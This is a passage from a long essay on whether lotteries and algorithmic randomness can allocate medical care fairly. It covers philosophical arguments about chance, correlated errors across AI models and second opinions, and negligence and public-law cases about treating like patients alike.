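The economist Peter Diamond made a related argument in 1967 against John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism. Harsanyi judged a policy by what an observer would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the kidney. If the hospital simply gives it to Ann, the observer's chance of getting it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or ½. If the hospital tosses a coin, the chance is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½, which is also ½, so the observer has no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond thought a fair-minded person might prefer it, because only the coin gives Ben a chance.

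Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, shows the problem with judging fairness from the position of an observer who doesn't know which person they will turn out to be. A school that always gave its last place to a white child over an equally qualified black child would pass this test, because the observer could turn out to be either child. But the black child was never going to be white, so under that policy she has no chance of getting the place.

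The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries without claiming that losers benefit from having had a chance. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010), he argues that every case for drawing lots relies on a "sanitizing effect". A lottery uses no reasons, so bad reasons can't influence it. A doctor can't favour a friend for Evusheld, for example, if a random number decides who gets it. But a lottery also excludes good reasons. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone therefore recommends lotteries only where the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones.

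### Is a chance worth anything?

The philosopher Tim Henning doubts that anyone has a duty to hold lotteries. In *From Choice to Chance?*, he points out that a chance of a kidney isn't part of a kidney, and he compares the chance to a can opener. Suppose several hungry people need the same can of food, and the organiser hands out openers before allocating the can. Everyone should want an opener, but it would be a bad joke to tell the people who went without food that at least they each got an opener. In the same way, a chance matters to a patient only because it might lead to the kidney.

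He also imagines a patient and a rival who both need a kidney. It could be allocated by a fair draw or given to the person whose name is already written on a piece of paper. The patient thinks the paper is equally likely to have her name or her rival's on it. Her prospects look the same to her either way, so she has no self-interested reason to give anything up for the draw. Counting the chance as a benefit on top of her prospects would count it twice.

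This is a strong objection to the idea that a chance partly satisfies a claim. Hugh Lazenby makes a milder criticism in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (2014). He accepts that a lottery can contribute to fairness, but only after we have made the outcome itself as fair as possible, so no improvement in the odds could make up for a less fair outcome.

Henning also answers Stone by arguing that lotteries aren't the only way to keep out bad reasons. A rescuer could choose a random date and save the person whose birthday comes next, even though this may give the two people very different odds. He thinks a rescuer may even just pick someone. That seems right for a stranger with one lifeboat, but less so for a hospital that makes hundreds of such choices and may have to prove that it didn't play favourites. The hospital could use the record of a draw as evidence.

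When patients have equal claims to a scarce resource, the dispute is only about whether a hospital must hold a lottery. Henning agrees that a hospital may hold one. A patient who loses a fair draw for a kidney therefore has no grounds to complain just because the choice was left to chance.

### Lotteries near the cut-off

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for deliberately adding chance to algorithms that allocate scarce goods. They object to the usual practice of giving the good to the highest scorers because, following Broome, they think it overrides everyone else's claim. They also argue that the scores are uncertain, so a strict ranking treats some people as less deserving because of errors in the data or the choice of model.

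Their basic proposal is a weighted lottery that picks one person at a time:

chance of being picked next = person's claim / total claims of everyone not yet picked

Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the strength of each claim is the patient's chance of surviving with it. If their chances are 0.51 and 0.49, a lottery weighted by those claims is almost even, whereas a strict ranking would give the second patient no chance of getting the kidney. But if their chances are 0.99 and 0.01, the second patient would get the kidney in about one of every hundred draws. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised this kind of objection to Broome, with the example of a medicine that one person needs to stay alive and another needs only to save a finger. It would be very unfair if the medicine went to the person who needed it only to save a finger.

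Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. For example, a clinic with 20 urgent appointments a day could give ten to the patients with the highest scores and draw lots for the other ten among those ranked 11th to 30th. The patient ranked 21st, who would otherwise get no appointment, would have a chance of nearly a half. The patient ranked 20th would give up a certain appointment for a chance of about a half.

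Another version uses predictive multiplicity to set the odds. The researchers tested it on Swiss unemployment records, aiming to select the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. They then drew lots for the remaining places, with each person's odds based on how many models had ranked that person in the top quarter. With one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places. Of those selected, 64.1% did stay unemployed for a year, compared with 64.3% under a strict ranking.

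A critic could say that losing even 0.2 points is too much when the good is a kidney. Jain's team replies that the loss may be illusory, because the scores are too uncertain to show who would benefit more. But when two patients' scores are that uncertain, a hospital loses nothing by drawing lots, and even a utilitarian can agree to it. The disagreement is about patients whose scores do show who would benefit more. Choosing between them by lottery sacrifices some expected benefit, and only someone who thinks, like Broome, that weaker claims deserve a chance has a reason to accept that loss.

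Others object that nobody can measure patients' claims well enough to set the weights. The researchers answer that every method of allocation has this problem. That is true, but a simple draw among patients whom doctors consider equal needs much less measurement.

None of this supports leaving the odds to accident. Jain's team concludes that the natural inconsistency of human decision-makers can't replace a lottery, because social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups and nobody has matched the odds to the strength of people's claims. They also reject lotteries in criminal trials, where a court must judge each defendant separately rather than compare them. Diagnosis seems more like a trial than like allocating kidneys, since it depends on what is wrong with one patient.

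### Is a varying model a fair lottery?

These arguments suggest five conditions for a fair medical lottery. The table compares UPMC's lotteries with a triage model whose answers happen to vary.

| Condition | UPMC's Covid-19 lotteries | Triage model that varies by accident |
|---|---|---|
| There isn't enough for everyone | 450 doses for 10,834 patients | Advice isn't scarce, though places in a queue may be |
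| The odds match the strength of the claims | Equal entries, adjusted for stated reasons | The odds follow the model's scores, which wording can shift |
| Somebody knows the odds | About 3.6% or 7.1% for Evusheld | Nobody does unless they run the same query many times |
| Patients can find out about the draw | A script for telling families | The patient sees one answer |
| Nobody can improve their own odds | Automatic entry and no exceptions | Anyone can ask again |

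Whether a lottery is fair depends mostly on scarcity. When two patients need one kidney, one has to go without. But reading one woman's scan correctly takes nothing from the next woman, so the hospital has no reason to offer either of them only a chance of a correct reading. Lazenby's ordering leads to the same conclusion, because the hospital could satisfy both claims. A radiologist's time for second readings may be scarce, though, and a hospital could reasonably draw lots for those readings among scans that seem equally doubtful.

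Triage for a full emergency department is harder, because a patient who moves up the queue pushes others down. If several patients are equally urgent, a random order could be as fair as order of arrival. A model that rated such patients level 2 or level 3 at random would put them in a roughly random order.

Sampling resembles Broome's weighted lottery, since a patient whom the model scores as more urgent has better odds of an urgent rating. But rewording the input or changing the temperature setting can change those odds even when the patient's claim to treatment stays the same. The variation also affects patients whose claims are unequal, so it can place someone with meningitis behind someone with a sprained ankle.

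The sampling doesn't sanitise the decision in Stone's sense either. The program draws a word only after the model has scored the patient's message, so any bias in the scores also biases the odds. UPMC's committee, by contrast, first chose its weights for reasons it could state, and the random numbers then kept other reasons from affecting the outcome.

A hospital could also get the right odds by luck, without anyone intending to treat patients equally. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (2009), Stone argues that a just allocation also requires fair treatment, which depends on the intentions of whoever allocates the good. Henning defines a lottery as a procedure designed to produce particular odds, which would exclude accidental variation.

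Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a good lottery lets the organiser, here the hospital, truthfully tell a loser, "you could easily have won". In his example, two 50-year-olds compete for a good that goes to whoever had the lower number in a university admissions lottery decades ago. The numbers were random, but the loser's number also decided which city he studied in, and so whom he met and how he lived. With a winning number he would have become a quite different person, which makes it harder to tell him truthfully that he could easily have won.

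If rerun variation decided the outcome, the hospital could say this honestly, because another run a second later might have gone the other way. The reassurance is less convincing for predictive multiplicity. A different copy of the image reader might have got her scan right, but the hospital installed this copy before she arrived, and a second scan would probably get the same reading. If her wording decided the outcome, the reassurance may be as empty as it is for the man with the old lottery number, because she might have needed different schooling or a different first language to write the message that worked.

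Saunders sets a lower standard than Broome or Spiekermann. He would accept a biased coin, as long as nobody knew which way it was biased. By that standard, a hospital might defend a model that gave patients unequal odds without anyone knowing, but only until someone tested it. Published tests of writing style have already given hospitals reason to check their models.

### Asking again

Suppose that a patient with an emergency sends a chatbot a message that draws the right, urgent advice 70% of the time. If she starts a new conversation for each try and the tries are independent, then

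chance of urgent advice at least once = 1 − 0.3^(number of tries)

Three tries raise the chance to 1 − 0.027, or about 97%. A person who knows that chatbots' answers vary and has time to check effectively holds more lottery tickets than one who trusts the first reply.

Repeated draws can be fair if all patients who lose have the same chance to try again. Every child who lost a Zolgensma draw went into the next one, and no patient who lost a remdesivir draw could try again. A chatbot, however, gives extra draws only to people who think to ask for them.

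The odds on each try may also differ between patients, because people with the same illness may describe it in different dialects, with different spelling, or without the medical terms that a model responds to. The table uses invented odds for three such people.

| Chance of urgent advice per try | One try | Two tries | Three tries | Four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
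| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% |

The person with a 30% chance would have to ask four times to do better than someone with a 70% chance who asks once. If she also has difficulty reading, she is probably less likely to know that asking again might help. UPMC gave extra entries to people from deprived neighbourhoods, whereas here the extra chances would tend to go to people who already had better odds.

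Someone who asks several times may hear the right advice and still not follow it. If each answer has a 70% chance of correctly sending her to hospital, asking three times gives her a 63% chance of getting a mixture of answers. If she follows the most urgent one, she goes to hospital 97% of the time, but if she follows the majority, she goes only 78% of the time. Someone who badly wants to stay at home may stop at the first reassuring answer, and he has a 66% chance of getting one within three tries, compared with 30% if he asks only once.

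People who don't need emergency care can be misled too. If the model wrongly sends them to hospital 10% of the time, asking it three times will produce at least one such answer 27% of the time. When the emergency department is full, anyone who acts on that answer may delay care for someone sicker.

Asking again helps only if the answer can change, which it rarely does at temperature 0. Within a conversation, earlier answers also influence later ones, so they aren't independent. A patient who gets the same wrong answer three times may well trust it more than if she had asked once.

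## Is it worse when one system makes the same error everywhere?

A patient who keeps getting the same wrong answer can try another chatbot or hospital, but this helps only if the new one doesn't make the same mistake. Creel and Hellman see nothing wrong with a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender, but they object when one institution after another makes the same bad decision about a person.

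### Rejected everywhere

More than a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same product, HireVue, to screen job candidates. If one employer rejects an applicant for a silly reason, she can apply to the next, but if they all use one program, its mistake may shut her out of most of the jobs she could do. Separate programs can have the same effect if their developers trained them on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite a 2020 finding that developers of medical deep learning systems drew their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

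Creel and Hellman think that excluding a person from a whole area of life needs a justification, because it limits her freedom and may leave her among the worst off. An arbitrary rule provides no justification, and even a rule that serves the employers' aims may not provide a sufficient one. They therefore want to make decisions less uniform, whether or not the rule is arbitrary.

Creel and Hellman's main proposal is to choose at random among equally good models for each decision. Suppose ten applicants are qualified for a job. One model picks everyone but Juan, and another, equally accurate, picks everyone but Alice. If ten employers all use the first model, all ten reject Juan. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, the chance that all ten reject him is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The models still make mistakes, but they think "it is better for these errors to be distributed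 rather than concentrated".

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm needn't leave more people without jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates are left without jobs however the firms rank them, because the runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next. If every firm instead hired anyone above a fixed score, using many algorithms would get more people hired, but only because that assumption creates extra jobs.

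This reply works for intensive care beds, whose number is also fixed, but not for diagnosis, because a hospital can treat everyone whose scan looks suspicious enough. That is much closer to hiring everyone above a fixed score.

### What a second opinion is worth

A patient needs only one correct diagnosis, so what she loses when every hospital uses the same model is an independent second opinion. The value of that opinion depends on how often the second reader misses what the first one missed:

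chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses the same case

If two radiologists at different hospitals each miss 10% of cancers, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same cancer 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). If they rely on the same image classifier, which also misses 10%, and the first always follows it while the second corrects only one in twenty of its misses, both will miss the same cancer 9.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.95). Out of 1,000 patients with cancer who visit both hospitals, both would wrongly clear 95 instead of 10.

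The second reading may also reassure patients more than it should. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and each reading misses 10% of cancers but never raises a false alarm. The first reading gives 910 patients the all-clear, and 10 of them (1.1%) have cancer. For patients who get a second all-clear from an independent reading, the risk falls to about 0.1%. If two hospitals use the same classifier, a patient cleared by both still has a 1.1% risk.

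Even a different reader loses its independence if it sees the first answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the physicians entered their own diagnoses with the case, although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where the model answered first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group only 3% of the time.

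### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the same wrong result everywhere because many providers use the same or similar models. Researchers measure it by comparing how often several systems fail together with how often they would if their errors were independent. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for commercial products in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. On one test of spoken commands, products from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. All three failed together on 12.9% of recordings, compared with about 2.7% if their errors had been independent.

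Language models share many errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

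The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% got none, although some of those may have been poor candidates. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none.

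More recent tests outside medicine also suggest that different models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

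Some of this overlap may arise only because some questions are harder than others. Two models that learned nothing from each other will still fail together on hard questions and succeed together on easy ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the data Kim's team had used, this time accounting for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

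But this method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot the models share can look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost independent of one another. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models.

When two models both get a patient's case wrong, she is just as badly off whether they failed because they had similar training or because her case was hard. The cause matters more to whoever arranges the second opinion. If the models failed because of similar training, a physician or a differently trained model might do better. If the scan doesn't show enough, the patient needs another test.

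The medical evidence is more mixed. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested five language models, all now old, on 2,133 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed. The models listed five possible diagnoses per case and left out the correct one in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis 51% of the time overall, but only 30% to 38% of the time when a model had missed it, so physicians and models missed the same cases more often than chance would predict.

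Still, the models shared wrong diagnoses with one another more often than with physicians. Adding one physician's list of diagnoses to a model's list improved accuracy for all five models, even though four of them were better than the average physician. Combining the five models' lists also helped, unlike the majority vote on Colombian law. The combined list contained the right diagnosis more often than any single model's list.

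*LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical advice, compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst. The average overlap score between two models was 0.24, or about 39 shared cases out of 100. The researchers conclude that most failures are specific to one model. A second model might well help a patient with one of the other 61 cases, but the 39 shared cases are still a substantial number.

Errors may also overlap more for some groups of patients. Toups and colleagues compared two image classifiers and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. For the darkest skin, the classifiers failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict. For the lightest skin, they failed together 1.5 points less often than predicted. A second classifier would therefore have been least useful to the patients with the darkest skin. Overall, the dermatologists' errors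 overlapped even more than the classifiers' did, but by about the same amount for every skin tone.

A hospital needs many cases to measure how often its own clinicians and a model err together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which clinicians err on 9.5% of cases, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err on 0.71%. The paper suggests rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

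### A certain loss for some or a risk for more

Suppose that 100 patients have cancer and two equally accurate image classifiers, A and B, each miss ten of them, including four whom both miss. In the table, a patient is assumed to get treatment if any reading finds the cancer.

| Arrangement | Missed at the first hospital | Still missed after a second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital uses A | 10 | 10 |
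| Every hospital picks A or B at random for each scan | 10 on average | 7 on average |
| The first hospital uses A and the second uses B | 10 | 4 |
| Every hospital runs both | 4 | 4 |

If every hospital uses A, ten patients have no chance of a correct reading, including six whose cancers B would have found. Choosing between A and B at random gives those six a chance, but only by putting at risk another six whom A would have diagnosed correctly. The average number of cancers missed at the first hospital stays the same.

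Random choice therefore does less for patients than for Juan and Alice. An employer with one vacancy can't hire everyone either model recommends, but a hospital can run both classifiers and follow up any scan that either flags. This would produce more false alarms but find six more cancers at the first reading than random choice would.

Running both A and B works because when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a radiologist can look again. Picking one at random hides the disagreement. If a model changes its answer because of a patient's first name, the change reveals a fault in the model but nothing about the patient's illness, so the hospital has no reason to preserve that variation. Uniformity can also hide disagreement among doctors. If every hospital used the same VALUEPRISM model, most families facing a given dilemma would hear the same recommendation, even where physicians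 are divided.

Whether random or systematic error is worse also depends on whether the patient can try again. Suppose one system always misses the same 2 of 100 patients, while another has an independent 10% chance of missing each patient on each reading. On a single reading, the consistent system misses 2 patients and the varying system misses 10 on average. If every patient is read twice, the consistent system still misses 2, while the varying system misses only 1 patient both times, on average.

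The consistent system is the better choice for someone with a suspected stroke, who may not have time for another attempt, even though two patients never had a chance. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* connects the use of one algorithm everywhere with Broome's complaint that winning was "never on the cards". That complaint matters, but addressing it here would mean missing eight more people. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that giving two people chances of 100% and 0% can be closer to what they deserve than giving each 50%, if their fair chances would be 90% and 10%.

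Patients screened every year for a slow-growing cancer have more than one chance of detection. A classifier that makes consistent errors could miss the same tumour each year until the tumour changed enough to look different, while one whose errors were independent would probably find it at a later screening. The consistent classifier becomes the better choice once the hospital knows which patients it fails, because a radiologist can read their scans.

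### Is a uniform error easier to correct?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that one shared algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove, because its rankings lead directly to the outcomes. When many algorithms interact, it is harder to tell which of them caused a bad result.

This advantage could be large in medicine. Suppose a classifier misreads scans that show a particular implant, and one scan in 10,000 shows it. A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year would see about two such errors and might put them down to bad luck. If 100 hospitals of that size used the same classifier and pooled their reports, they would have about 200 errors with an obvious common feature, and one update could fix the problem for all of them. If each hospital used a different classifier with its own fault, somebody would have to find and fix 100 separate faults.

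A uniform error is easier to correct once somebody notices it, but it can be harder to notice. Hospitals can take years to learn that they missed a cancer. They also lose one of the usual warnings, because a second hospital with the same classifier will probably confirm the mistake.

The record of commercial systems also gives little reason to expect shared errors to disappear as products improve. Toups and colleagues followed speech, text and image products from 2020 to 2022. When a product improved, cases that all its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but, on average, only 10% of those it did fix. In one test, an Amazon product corrected 78 errors that both its competitors also made, but it introduced 78 new errors that both also made.

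These were separate companies that often couldn't see one another's failures. A developer whose single model served every hospital would at least be responsible for all of its errors, so the figures don't refute Hedden and Raghavan. But to find those errors, the developer would still need readings from people or models that didn't make the same ones, such as radiologists who read a sample of scans without seeing the classifier's answer.

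## Does the law require that like patients be treated alike?

A patient who learns that someone with the same illness got better advice will rarely win a case on that ground alone. Courts and regulators mostly ask whether a decision was reasonable, whether the process was fair, and whether a protected group fared worse. The closest thing to a legal rule that like cases be treated alike comes from an English judgment about a cancer drug, and it applies only to public bodies.

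### What counts as negligent care

In 1954 John Bolam suffered serious hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. His doctor had given him no muscle relaxant, and staff had barely restrained him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

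Under this test, two patients with the same illness can lawfully get different care as long as responsible doctors would support each choice. The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, for example because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. The case concerned a two-year-old who had trouble breathing and suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come. His family lost because the Lords found the defence's expert evidence logical.

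Pennsylvania's Supreme Court set out an American version, the "two schools of thought" doctrine, in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992). Where competent doctors disagree, a physician has a defence if he or she proves that a "considerable number" of respected professionals would have chosen the same treatment.

Both tests fit choices of treatment better than diagnoses. In *D'Angelis v. Zakuto* (1989), a Pennsylvania appeal court refused to apply the two-schools defence to a doctor accused of failing to recognise an illness. In the English case *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist had read a biopsy from a man's foot as a harmless ulcer when it showed melanoma. The judge doubted that *Bolam* suited such a case, because the pathologist hadn't been choosing between two reasonable options. He thought he was still bound by it, but used *Bolitho* to reject the defence expert's view and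 found for the patient.

If a model picks at random between two plans that competent doctors would accept, negligence law gives the patient no complaint about the plan itself, but she may have one about what the doctor told her. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors in the UK must tell patients about reasonable alternatives to a treatment and about the risks that matter to them. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether an alternative is reasonable is a matter of professional opinion. A patient who would have wanted to stay in hospital overnight could complain that nobody mentioned the option if her doctor knew, or should have known, that it was reasonable.

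### Relying on an answer that other words would reverse

Suppose a nurse types a patient's symptoms into a triage model, gets the advice "see a doctor this week" and passes it on to the patient, who turns out to have had an emergency. The patient's lawyer then shows that the model would have returned "emergency" if the nurse had used a synonym.

A court would probably start with the advice rather than the synonym. Whether the nurse was negligent depends on whether a competent nurse could have given the same advice on the same facts. The model's consistency doesn't change the answer, because the nurse remains responsible for her own advice.

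The instability matters most when the nurse couldn't have spotted the error and her defence is that it was reasonable to trust the tool. Courts judge reasonableness by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The hospital wasn't liable because nobody knew this could happen, but Lord Denning remarked that it would be negligent to make the same mistake again. Researchers have now published many tests in which rewording a query changed a model's answer, so a hospital would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known of the risk.

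The hospital might reply that nobody else checks either. *Bolam* gives that reply some weight, though under *Bolitho* a judge could ask whether it is logical to skip a check that takes seconds. Washington's Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A woman in her early thirties had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors hadn't measured her eye pressure, because the disease affects only about one in 25,000 people under 40 and the profession didn't routinely test that age group. The court held the doctors liable because the test was cheap and harmless. Few other courts have followed *Helling*, and the comparison is imperfect because running a model again, though also cheap, produces false alarms that somebody has to follow up.

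The hospital is better placed than the nurse to find the problem, because it chose the model and can test it on many cases. It may also be liable for advice that no clinician gave. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust liable for the misleading information. A hospital that makes a chatbot the first point of contact for patients would have trouble arguing that it isn't responsible for the chatbot's advice.

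### Proving that a check would have helped

A patient who proves carelessness must also show a more than 50% chance that proper care would have prevented the harm. This rule produces odd results when a model's answers vary by chance.

Suppose the model's first run for a patient returned "wait", but reasonable care required running it again and acting on the most urgent answer. Suppose also that prompt treatment would have saved her from harm. If the runs are independent, the table gives the chance that at least one extra run would have identified the emergency.

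| Model's chance of saying "emergency" | One extra run | Two extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 91% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patient in the top row can prove her case if reasonable care required one extra run, but the patient in the middle row can do so only if it required two. The patient in the bottom row, whose wording always produces the wrong answer, would have to show that a careful hospital would have tried other wordings or had a nurse read her message. So the patients for whom the model is most often wrong would find it hardest to win.

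English law gives the patient with the 30% chance no partial compensation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate for a lost chance. The patient in the middle row might recover about 30% of her loss under the rule that Massachusetts's highest court adopted in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

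### Idaho's budget formula

Public bodies have duties that private hospitals don't. The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law (a fair procedure), and courts treat some public benefits as property. The most detailed ruling applying this rule to a care algorithm is *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 decision by the US District Court for the District of Idaho.

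Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people with low incomes, was supporting about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities so that they could live outside institutions. An assessor visited each person, ticked boxes about needs such as feeding and toileting, and entered the results into a program that set a yearly budget:

budget = fixed starting amount + an adjustment for each recorded fact

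For one woman, the program started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and continued through the remaining fields. When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, some of them sued.

A formula like this is consistent, since two people with the same entries get the same budget. The judge was concerned that the state had built it on bad data and never checked it. Officials had started with 3,512 people's records and thrown out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a person's budget as $24 million. The software used only 733 records. The judge put the unused share at 66%, which roughly fits the 2,200 records left after the first cut, but 79% of the original 3,512 went unused. One region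 was also substantially under-represented.

The state argued that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. The judge answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. Officials pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics". Officials knew they should recalculate the formula each year but had not done so, and they had never checked whether it was cutting budgets arbitrarily.

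Under an earlier procedure, staff could reconsider the program's figure, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with low budgets had the most reason to seek a review, so that percentage may overstate the share of all budgets that were too low. The state then abolished the procedure, which left a formal appeal as the main way to correct a mistake.

The appeal worked badly. Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", which nobody had defined. The state didn't tell them why it had turned down their first request. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help. A difference of a few points in the assessor's scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but participants couldn't use the booklet at a hearing because its publisher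 feared losing sales if people copied it.

The judge decided how much process the state owed by using the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far additional safeguards would reduce it, and the cost of those safeguards to the government. He held that the unreliable formula "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". Although he said the court was "not requiring perfection", he ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests, define its standard, find each participant a competent helper for the appeal, and let people challenge their scores.

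"Arbitrary" in this ruling means badly founded, and a formula can be badly founded even if it treats like cases exactly alike. If a state used a language model whose budgets changed from run to run, the changes would be strong evidence of a risk of error, the second *Mathews* factor. But the state might satisfy the court by testing the model, giving reasons and providing an effective appeal, even if the model still sometimes gave similar people different initial budgets.

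Winning the case didn't quickly produce a better system. A federal appeals court had already upheld an order against cutting budgets without proper notice (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015), and the parties settled in 2016. The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers helped bring the case, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has still not introduced a fair replacement and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

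### Federal agencies and the "class of one"

The test for federal agencies in the United States comes closer to requiring consistency. Courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must look at the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. In *Independent Petroleum Association v. Babbitt* (1996), a federal appeals court added that an agency must treat similar cases similarly unless it can give a legitimate reason for the difference.

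An agency that let a model whose output varies randomly decide benefit claims would be open to legal challenge, because that variation isn't a legitimate reason to treat like claims differently. However, a court that finds a decision arbitrary usually sends it back to the agency. The person then gets a better explanation or a new decision, which may be another refusal.

The Constitution also guarantees equal protection of the laws. Most equal protection cases concern groups, but in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a "class of one". Grace Olech had asked her village to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Court held that a person can sue if officials intentionally treat her differently from others in a similar position and have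 no rational basis for it.

A patient of a public hospital might compare her case to Olech's, but nobody intends the outcome of a random draw. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a sex discrimination case, the Court said that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. So even a hospital that knows its model fails people who use lay words may not intend to fail them.

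The other obstacle is *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), in which the Court refused to let a public employee bring a class-of-one claim over the loss of her job. It reasoned that some decisions depend on so many individual judgements that different treatment is an accepted result. Its example was a police officer who can't stop every car on a road where everyone is speeding. A driver who gets a ticket can't challenge it just because other drivers didn't get one.

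Clinical judgement looks more like the officer's choice than the village's 15-foot rule. A fixed triage protocol is closer to the village's rule, because a court could easily see when a hospital had departed from it. A hospital that used a language model instead could hardly claim that the model's random draws were professional discretion.

### Herceptin in Swindon

English courts can strike down a public body's decision as irrational, which normally means that no reasonable body could have made it. In *R (on the application of Rogers) v Swindon NHS Primary Care Trust* (2006), the Court of Appeal used this test to strike down a policy that treated clinically identical patients differently.

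Ann Rogers had early breast cancer of a type that responds to the drug Herceptin. Trials had suggested that it roughly halved the risk of the cancer coming back, but regulators had so far licensed it only for late-stage disease. Without it, her lawyers said, she had a 57% chance of dying of breast cancer within ten years. A course cost about £26,000. She borrowed £5,000, paid for two doses and couldn't afford a third. Her local NHS trust funded the drug only in exceptional cases. It refused to fund hers, and her own doctor agreed that her case wasn't exceptional.

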